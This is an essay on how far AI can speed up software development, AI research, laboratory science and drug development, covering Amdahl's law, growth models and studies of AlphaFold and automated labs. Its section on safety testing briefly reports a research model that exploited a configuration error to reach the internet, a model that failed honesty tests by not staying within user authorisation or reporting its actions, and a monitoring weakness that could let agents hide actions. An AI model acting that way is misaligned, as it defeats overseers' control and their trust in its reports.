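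The additional code could be worth little, though this is more plausible in the app stores than at He's company. At the company, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer was producing about 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features, and longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These results count against gaming the target, but customers may still not want some of the new features. In the app stores, AI lets people publish apps that would not have been worth writing before.

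Limited demand would produce the same pattern in app stores. People have limited time for apps, and search rankings can show them only so many new ones. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish limited demand from low quality. App stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where demand may behave differently.

The remaining explanation is delay, and both studies give it some support. At He's company, the gain from AI grew from 1.5 times after three months of use to 2 times after nine. The rise in releases on GitHub was also gradual, and the app store data cover barely a year of AI agents. He and colleagues attribute the growing gains to accumulated use, but Demirer and colleagues credit better models. They found that the gains of early Claude Code users jumped when a stronger model came out, while autocomplete users, whose model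 stayed the same, showed no such growth. He's data can't settle this, because an invented release date, in a month with no new model, had an apparent effect as large as some of the real ones. Either way, these figures probably understate what the same tools and their successors will eventually do.

### What slow share would Amdahl's law imply?

It is tempting to read the size of the slow stages straight off these results. Suppose interactive agents make coding 2.09 times faster, because developers make 2.09 times as many commits, and the whole process 1.2 times faster, because they issue 1.2 times as many releases. Then

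1.2 = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/2.09], so p = 0.32

and 68 percent of the original time went on stages that AI did not speed up. Instant coding could then make the whole process no more than about 1.5 times faster. But if lines of code are the measure of coding speed, the slow share comes out at 81 percent and the limit at about 1.2, which developers have already reached. The studies don't show which measure is right, or whether either is.

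More fundamentally, Amdahl's law is about latency, but these figures measure throughput. Developers at He's company finished twice as many pull requests, yet an AI-written one took 22 percent longer from start to finish than a comparable one without AI. Developers can also shift their time between stages after adopting AI, which changes the number of releases even if no stage gets faster.

Measuring time directly would be better but has become harder. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much time AI saves developers and concluded that its new data were unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Developers who run several AI agents at once also can't easily say how long any one task took.

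## What limits AI research that AI itself carries out

Researchers do nearly all AI research on computers, with no patients and little factory work. They can often check automatically whether a change helped, and they can use each improved model to work on the next. If bottlenecks keep progress gradual even here, they will probably do so in fields that depend on experiments with cells or people. But slow progress in those fields wouldn't imply slow progress in AI research, since AI could improve its own design quickly while drug trials take as long as ever.

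A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow AI research down, as could the months it takes to train a large model. AI may lack the judgement to choose what to work on. Researchers working in parallel, whether human or AI, also repeat each other's work. A company may have to wait for safety tests before it can use or sell what it has built.

### Figures from the laboratories

The best-known evidence of automation comes from AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Yet Chan and colleagues, who include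 employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

Amdahl's law makes this gap unsurprising. Anthropic weighted the tasks behind the 26 percent by staff time. If AI cut the time spent on those tasks to zero and nothing else changed, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The 80 percent can't be used in the formula because it is a share of code, not of time. Anthropic says that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if coding had become eight times faster, research as a whole would be twice as fast only if coding had previously taken up 57 percent of research time.

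When AI automates some tasks, staff can move to the remaining ones, as in Jones's model, but their pay is only part of the cost of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives one estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. At that share, with θ = −1 and computing costs unchanged, making 26 percent of the human work free would make research 1.2 times as fast.

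Another explanation for the gap is that new ideas may be getting harder to find, in which case AI could be preventing a slowdown. Growth in computing power also hides changes in the pace of research. By one estimate, better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would therefore make the horizon grow only 46 percent faster.

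Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic's researchers put their productivity gain at about fourfold, while technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4 to 2 times. Finally, the rise from 1 to 26 percent is so recent that many of its effects may not have reached a finished model. Progress should speed up visibly over the next year or so if this delay is the main explanation, but more AI-written code will change little if the slow tasks are.

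### Two conditions for acceleration that sustains itself

AI research could accelerate for a while because companies buy more chips and hire more people. It is harder to know whether it could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers, with each improvement in AI speeding up the next. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, derives two conditions for this self-sustaining acceleration.

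Tadepalli defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of research output a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do by μ (mu) percent. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both of these are above 1:

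efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/[(1 − σ)β]

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much of the extra research effort speeds up progress instead of duplicating other work. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so tasks are weak links, meaning that low output in one task limits total output.

If AI's efficiency improves fast enough but its capability doesn't, AI's tasks take almost no compute and the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, which is the Baumol effect. Fast enough capability gains alone let AI do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to be shared across all of it. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. Without enough of these gains, the workforce can't grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

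He estimated both returns by comparing how fast AI improved with how fast research staff grew. Efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year and staff numbers grew about 2.4-fold, so the efficiency returns are just above 1. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
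| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Progress accelerated indefinitely in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence and much of that evidence is poor. In another 37 percent of the simulations, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

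The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He then uses 96 METR test tasks to estimate how working time divides between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before.

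But METR chose those tasks to test AI models, not to represent what researchers do. If real research contains more long projects, each doubling will automate less. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range for this input, each doubling automates 30 percent and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. If σ is also 0, they fall to about 0.5.

The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, because its chips only run automated researchers. Tadepalli calls this omission critical, and it probably makes acceleration look too easy. Two other simplifications may make acceleration look too hard. The human share of tasks never reaches zero, so full automation is impossible in the model, and an AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task.

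### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Tadepalli's conditions describe what eventually happens as AI technology improves without limit, but not when. They could hold even if feedback is weak today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors estimate how strong the feedback is now and find that it is probably too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

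Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, the second is how much AI's abilities improve when algorithms do, and the third is how much research effort rises when AI's abilities improve. They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The second is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. The third must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research productivity for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, that upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

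The actual gain per point seems to be below the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold rise. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and the estimate covers people's own tasks, which are only part of research.

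But the threshold is uncertain. Another estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. With the other figures unchanged, that lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which a fourfold gain would cross but a twofold gain, about 4 percent per point, would not. An average since early 2025 also doesn't show any recent strengthening, which they consider likely. In a note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The finding is therefore only weak evidence about the next two years, though it is reasonable evidence about the past two.

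### Research judgement

AI is likely to help most with tasks where a computer can check the result with little computation, such as making an existing program run faster. It is likely to help less with deciding which new design deserves a month of computing time, because nobody knows whether the choice was right until the month is over.

Amdahl's law also applies to these gains, because training requires several processes and AI may improve only some of them. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls unless AI improves the other processes too. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

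The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Choosing well between options is also easier than coming up with them, so the 64 percent may overstate how much of a senior researcher's job AI can do.

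### Computing power for experiments

Most computing power in AI research goes to experiments. By one estimate, only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips, which would limit their progress unless they could learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

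Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates of how easily researchers can replace computing power come from measuring that power in different ways. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that each can easily replace the other. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of an experiment at nearly full size rose faster than wages. If research needs experiments of that size, the data suggest that people can't replace them at all.

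If researchers and computing power substitute easily for each other, AI that matched human researchers could plausibly set off self-sustaining acceleration. Otherwise, it could do so only if ideas became so much easier to find as the field advanced that a fixed number of human researchers could also have set it off. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible.

Their data can't settle the matter because they had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was a third of the computing used for training, at every company and in every year. This fixes the number of full-size experiments a company could run, and they warn that the estimate based on such experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The 10 percent estimate for OpenAI implies nine times as much computing for research as for final training, although this ratio and the assumed one may not count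 the same things.

Better ways to predict large-scale results from small experiments would ease the shortage of computing power. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power that one full-size experiment would use. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether progress accelerates indefinitely. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small experiments as the largest models grew.

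Past progress in algorithms may also have depended on growth in computing power. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, one of those Tadepalli uses for his efficiency estimate, accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as models get larger contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that would have helped at any size contributed only about 2.6. If the supply of chips stopped growing, many future gains that depend on larger models might never appear. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1 if it included only the gains that don't depend on size.

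That is an extreme case, since companies already have enough chips to benefit from many such changes. Still, a shortage of computing power is probably the best-supported reason to doubt that AI research can accelerate for long through better software alone, though it is a weaker reason to expect a slowdown while companies keep adding chips.

### Training time and parallel work

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI fully automated AI research and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They start from an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Under typical estimates of the returns to research, each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take 17 months.

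If the series continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues recognise that something must stop it before then, but the historical data behind the calculation can't show what will do so or when.

Training runs may limit the pace of AI research, because they can take three months or more. If progress were ten times faster than it is now, the field would advance in three months as far as it now does in two and a half years, so a model would be badly out of date before its training finished. Chan and colleagues say companies could use shorter runs or keep improving a model they had already trained, but that it is unclear how far either approach can go.

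Adding automated researchers may not shorten this wait. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could already run the equivalent of at least 2 million top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models. Trammell (2026) asks how many of them could do useful work at once in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

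In AI research, many computations can't start until earlier ones finish, and extra chips let a company run more experiments at once without making any single one faster. Automated researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and learn from one another's results. Copies of the same model may work together less well than people in one respect, because they tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

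Most growth models, including Tadepalli's, assume that doubling research effort raises the pace of progress by the same proportion however many researchers there already are. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much effort can be useful at one time, and asks how quickly better tools raise it. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, it doesn't change the outcome. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, progress still explodes, though later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

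Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell thinks automation will probably still lead to an explosion. Because AI systems can share code and experimental records without years of training, switching from human to automated researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once, and progress might still reach it later. He proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping. A company could run this experiment now, and it would provide better evidence about the limit than further analysis of historical growth rates.

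### Safety testing before release

Safety problems have already delayed OpenAI's work. Miranda's *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026) reported in August that the company had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding risks in its next model, Astra. In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI tightened security and cut the models off from the internet.

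OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new model than the company had planned.

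In these cases, testing or the repairs that followed it became the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. But the delays were short, and OpenAI may have spent some of the time before GPT-6.2 making it more capable. Cancelling a release does not necessarily slow AI research, because a company can still use the model internally. Pausing training or banning internal use affects research directly, and OpenAI now requires a safety review before its own staff can use a model for practical work.

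Delays of this length would hold back much more progress if research sped up. At ten times the present pace, a two-week pause would hold back as much progress as is now made in 20 weeks. Companies would then have a strong reason to shorten the tests, and AI can help with that. During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, and the agents found flaws that the company had not known about.

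Faster tests still have to catch the important problems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A company can also choose to test less, although it can't choose to end a chip shortage, and a rival's new release gives it a reason to cut testing.

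## Laboratory experiments and automated laboratories

AI researchers can test most of their ideas on a computer, but biologists and materials scientists usually have to make something and measure it. AI can now predict the results of some of those measurements. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Many scientists said that AlphaFold had solved this problem, so protein structure is where prediction should be most likely to replace experiments.

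### Why predictions still need experiments

In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) describe how the biochemist Andrea Pauli used AlphaFold to study fertilisation in zebrafish. Her group knew that a protein on the egg, Bouncer, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions led them to suspect that Bouncer recognises a group of three sperm proteins joined together, including one that nobody had connected with reproduction. The group then had to run experiments to test this.

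Such checks matter because even confident predictions can be wrong. A team led by Tom Terwilliger compared about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones and estimated that 10 percent of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. The team concluded that the predictions are best treated as very useful hypotheses, according to Berkeley Lab, whose researchers took part. The American technical university RPI (2026) reports that its researchers found that leading structure predictors routinely produce physically impossible results. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a particular molecule is attached.

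Experiments also provide the data for the next model. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had determined over five decades. ISTA, an Austrian research institute, describes work that guides AlphaFold with new experimental data to capture how proteins move. But in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Couteiral doubts that a shortage of structures is the main reason newer models have improved so little.

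### Structural biology after AlphaFold

Before AlphaFold, determining one protein structure took months or years and could cost $100,000 or more. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures for free in July 2021 and had released more than 200 million a year later. Hill and Stein counted the experimental structures that laboratories deposited in the main public archive up to early 2024 and found that the rate of deposits hardly changed. Over 60 percent of the deposits near the end of the period used data from after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

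Structural biologists changed how they worked. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and calculate the structure from the resulting pattern. The calculation is easier if they start from the structure of a similar protein. Researchers had used this shortcut for just under half of the proteins that were unlike any laboratories had already solved, and that share rose by 21 percentage points. They often used an AlphaFold prediction as the starting structure.

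AlphaFold made the calculation easier, but researchers still had to grow crystals and take them to an X-ray facility. If those steps take most of the time, Amdahl's law would explain why output barely rose. Researchers may also have used the time they saved to attempt harder proteins. Hill and Stein suggest that some may keep doing experiments simply because they trained to do them, although leading journals still publish the results at about the same rate.

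Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold submit 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures than others in the field. Hill and Stein's flat total is better evidence about the speed of the whole field because it counts everyone's output. The difference between the groups may also partly reflect who adopts AlphaFold, since Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to do so. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

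AlphaFold had a clearer effect on which proteins scientists study. Before its release, only 8 percent of the proteins in a well-documented database had an experimental structure. Excluding papers that reported structures, Hill and Stein compared research on the rest, for which the predictions were new information, with research on proteins whose structure was already known. After the release, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by 2024 the gap had reached 35 to 40 percent. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also found that a long decline in experimental work on novel proteins had stopped.

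AlphaFold may not have caused all of this increase. Only about 2 percent of protein papers cited it in 2024, too few to explain a rise of 35 percent unless most scientists who benefited did not cite it. Hill and Stein think under-citation is likely. They also compared proteins just long enough to be in AlphaFold's database with ones that were too short, and found more new research on the longer ones. This supports a causal effect, but the estimated increase for 2024 ranges from twofold to 200-fold.

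The extra research has not visibly reached drug discovery. Hill and Stein found no increase in tests of whether potential drugs bind to the previously unsolved proteins, but their estimates are noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests private. A delay would make sense because researchers need to know what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease before looking for a drug. Studies linking these proteins to disease have increased, so the drug tests may follow. AlphaFold removed one bottleneck for these proteins, and slower experiments on cells and animals seem to be the next one.

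### One cycle in an automated laboratory

Laboratory work often repeats a cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing. AI can do more of the thinking and robots more of the handling, but some of the time is spent waiting for a reaction to finish or a cell to grow.

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of such a cycle in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. They wanted a cheaper recipe for making protein with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The test protein glows, so an instrument can measure how much each recipe produces.

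| Step | What happened | Kind of work | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing 78 recipes for each plate | Thinking | GPT-5 |
| Make: mixing | Combining the ingredients, with four copies of each recipe | Handling | Robots, after people had prepared and loaded the ingredients |
| Make: reaction | Keeping the mixtures at 30°C, usually for 20 hours | Waiting | Nobody |
| Test | Measuring how brightly each mixture glowed | Handling | Robots |
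| Analyse | Comparing the results and suggesting what to try next | Thinking | GPT-5 |

The 20-hour reaction sets a minimum length for each round, but it accounted for little of this project's duration. The reactions in six rounds add up to five days, and the project took six months. Even in the last three rounds, which took two months, the reactions made up only about 4 percent of the time. Much of the rest presumably went on running dozens of plates per round and on human work, such as fixing problems with ingredients that the robots could not dispense accurately. Waiting matters much more in other kinds of biology. If each round needed mice to grow for three months, six rounds would take at least a year and a half, however fast the AI and the robots were.

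The laboratory tested 36,000 recipes, or about 200 a day. Each reaction used 20 microlitres, which would cost about 3 cents at the ingredient prices of the previous best recipe. Testing a recipe four times therefore cost roughly 13 cents, excluding plates, equipment and staff. Commercial kits are far more expensive. One has a list price equivalent to $800,000 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous best recipe. OpenAI says that at the scale of automated laboratories, ingredient cost becomes the limit. This is a small Baumol effect, in which cheaper handling makes materials a larger share of the total cost.

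The best new recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the previous best, but GPT-5 was only partly responsible for the reduction. A litre of the new mixture was about 23 percent cheaper. Most of that saving must have come from using less bacterial extract and DNA, which had made up over 90 percent of the cost. The laboratory's protocol set a standard amount of each for all reactions, so GPT-5 does not seem to have chosen the smaller amounts. GPT-5 did find recipes that yielded 27 percent more protein than the previous best, but people helped by improving the extract and the DNA partway through and by giving the model the earlier team's paper.

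Besides loading the machines, people wrote the robots' protocols, bought the new ingredients GPT-5 specified and retested promising recipes by hand in larger tubes. The $422 figure comes from those manual tests. In the robots' small wells, the same recipe gave only about a tenth as much protein per litre, so the fast test was an imperfect guide to how a recipe would perform in the larger tubes. Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty told R&D World that humans had also chosen the scientific goal.

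Only two of the 480 plates the AI designed had serious flaws, partly because software rejected designs the laboratory could not run. But the task suited automation unusually well, since every recipe produced a single number within about a day. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in large enough amounts for a standard laboratory test to detect.

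### The A-Lab and its disputed discoveries

In materials science, checking what the robots had made was harder. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California uses AI to choose recipes for inorganic powders and interpret the results, while robots do the experiments. Its developers reported in November 2023 that it had run 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. That is about nine experiments for each claimed success.

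The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop repeated the analysis and concluded that the A-Lab had probably discovered nothing new. Chemistry World (2024) reports Palgrave's view that two thirds of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of known ones. In the known compounds, different atoms can occupy the same positions at random, but the predictions assigned every atom a fixed place. He also called the AI's reading of the X-ray measurements "completely novice human level". Their critique later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues).

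Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied that a human could do a better analysis, but the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) then conceded part of the dispute, saying that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the measurements by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They removed one more compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

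The corrected result still supports the claim that the laboratory can make most of the compounds it attempts, with about ten experiments for each confirmed one, but not the claim that the A-Lab discovered dozens of new materials. The robots finished in 17 days, but the corrected analysis came out more than two years later. If other laboratories automate synthesis before they can reliably identify what they have made, identification is likely to delay them too.

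### Ranking what to test first

AI can also help by reducing the number of experiments that fail, even if no experiment runs faster. The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl model AI this way. In their model, scientists can test only a few of a very large number of possible hypotheses, and AI helps by ranking which to test first.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate materials, of which 10 work, and can test 50 a month. If it tests them in random order, it finds one working material every two months on average. If an AI ranking puts five of the working materials among the top 50, the laboratory finds all five in the first month. Discoveries per month rise tenfold at first, although each test takes as long as before. The gain then shrinks, because the other five are scattered among the remaining 950 candidates.

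This kind of gain also has a ceiling. A perfect ranking can increase successes per test at most a hundredfold when one test in 100 succeeds, and at most twofold when one in two does. Ranking is therefore most valuable where experiments are slow and nearly always fail, as in much of drug discovery. The benefit also depends on how well the test predicts results outside the laboratory, since a material or molecule that does well there may fail in a factory or a patient.

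### More papers and more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more scientific papers need not mean more progress, and that AI could even slow science down. Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group that studies innovation policy, also mentions the risk of many low-quality studies. It adds that AI may draw scientists towards questions for which good data already exist, while the most important bottlenecks remain.

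Science could slow down in this way even if the number of good papers rises. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 200 are worth reading, and AI raises those numbers to 10,000 and 500. A scientist who has time for 100 papers, and cannot tell in advance which are good, used to find 20 useful ones and now finds five. Peer reviewers would face the same problem, much like the code reviewers at He's company.

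AlphaFold probably provides the best reply. In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu found that structural biologists published no more papers than before, but citations to their new projects rose by 10 percent. Together with the shift towards little-studied proteins, this suggests that AI can change what scientists work on without flooding the literature. Citations are an imperfect measure, because papers may attract them just for using a fashionable tool. AI could also help scientists find the papers worth reading, which would reduce the problem in the example above.

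But AlphaFold had advantages that most AI tools for science lack. Its developers tested it on structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published, and each of its predictions comes with a confidence score. A program that writes plausible papers has no such check, so AlphaFold's record is weak evidence of whether such programs will help. A 2024 paper claimed large gains from AI in materials discovery, but MIT has disowned it, so it cannot serve as evidence.

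## Whether better drug candidates need fewer clinical trials

Only about 10 percent of the drugs that enter clinical trials succeed, according to Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. If AI helped companies choose drugs that work, it could therefore make a large difference without shortening any trials. Testing usually has three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate a drug, and phase 2 provides the first real evidence of whether it helps patients. Phase 3 tests it in many more patients and usually includes the pivotal trial, which is the main basis for the regulator's decision.

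Amodei speculated in an interview that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs, but Asimov Press objects that a company still has to recruit and follow patients, however good its drug is.

### Better tools and fewer drugs per dollar

In 2012 Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over 60 years, research spending per approved drug rose nearly 100-fold.

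Drug discovery tools improved enormously over the same decades. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) repeats the earlier paper's list of gains. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster from the 1970s on, and the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s. Productivity fell anyway, which is a warning for AI, because AI has so far mostly sped up the same early steps. The decline doesn't prove that the tools were useless, since productivity might have fallen even faster without them.

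The 2012 paper offered four explanations. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, often cheap older ones, which Scannell and his colleagues called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators tighten their rules after safety failures and rarely loosen them. Companies got into the habit of adding staff and money. And the industry relied too heavily on molecular biology and mass screening, which produced many molecules that bind to a target but few that help patients.

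A more popular explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely specify what made those drugs easy, and risk circular reasoning by inferring the difficulty from the fall in productivity they want to explain.

AI might improve on mass screening, but it can't lower the standard that old drugs set. Drugs fail in trials more often than they did in the 1970s, but either worse selection or a higher standard would have that effect, so the historical record doesn't separate the two causes well.

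### How many candidates an approval takes

A drug has to pass every phase, so the success rates multiply:

candidates needed per approval = 1 / (phase 1 rate × phase 2 rate × phase 3 rate × approval rate)

Suppose the success rates are 50, 30 and 60 percent in the three trial phases and 90 percent at regulatory review. Then 8.1 percent of candidates are approved, so each approval takes 12.3 candidates on average. These rates are illustrative, but the result is close to the range in Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023), which is 9 to 14 percent, or 7 to 11 candidates per approval.

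The next table shows how many drugs have to enter each phase for one approval, and what that costs. The cost is based on invented figures of $20 million per drug for preparation and phase 1, $30 million for phase 2 and $150 million for phase 3.

| Change | Enter phase 1 | Enter phase 2 | Enter phase 3 | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 6.2 | 1.9 | $710 million |
| Phase 1 success rises from 50% to 85% | 7.3 | 6.2 | 1.9 | $608 million |
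| Phase 2 success rises from 30% to 45% | 8.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 | $566 million |
| Both | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.9 | $498 million |
| Every candidate succeeds | 1 | 1 | 1 | $200 million |

A higher success rate in one phase reduces the number of drugs that must enter that phase and earlier ones per approval, but not the number that must enter later ones. Even the large improvement in phase 1 therefore does not change the number of phase 2 and phase 3 programmes per approval. The improvement in phase 2 is proportionally smaller but saves more money. In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) describes a more detailed model that he and his colleagues used to compare equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates throughout drug development. Raising clinical success rates, especially around phase 2, had the greatest effect.

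Mint's *AI is transforming the pharma industry for the better* cites another model, in which early-stage improvements alone raise the success rate of the whole pipeline from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. That wouldn't necessarily produce nearly twice as many medicines, because if companies are short of patients for phase 2, the extra drugs that survive phase 1 will only lengthen the queue.

The benefit of better selection therefore depends on which phase is the bottleneck. If it is phase 3, even perfect selection couldn't quite double the number of approvals in this example, because almost two drugs enter phase 3 for every approval. If it is phase 2, perfect selection could raise approvals sixfold.

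### Why a slightly better test can beat ten times more screening

Companies choose drug candidates by testing them on proteins, cells and animals, and increasingly with computer models. A test's predictive validity is how well it predicts what happens in patients. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation, which is 0 if the test is useless and 1 if it ranks drugs exactly as trials in patients would.

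In the model, each compound has a test score and a true quality that only testing in patients can reveal. Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The company takes forward the compounds that score above a cut-off, and it can set a higher cut-off if it tests more compounds. The table shows the share of chosen compounds that work when one in 100 compounds in the collection would work in patients.

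| Correlation between test and patients | Company chooses the top 1 in 1,000 | Company chooses the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

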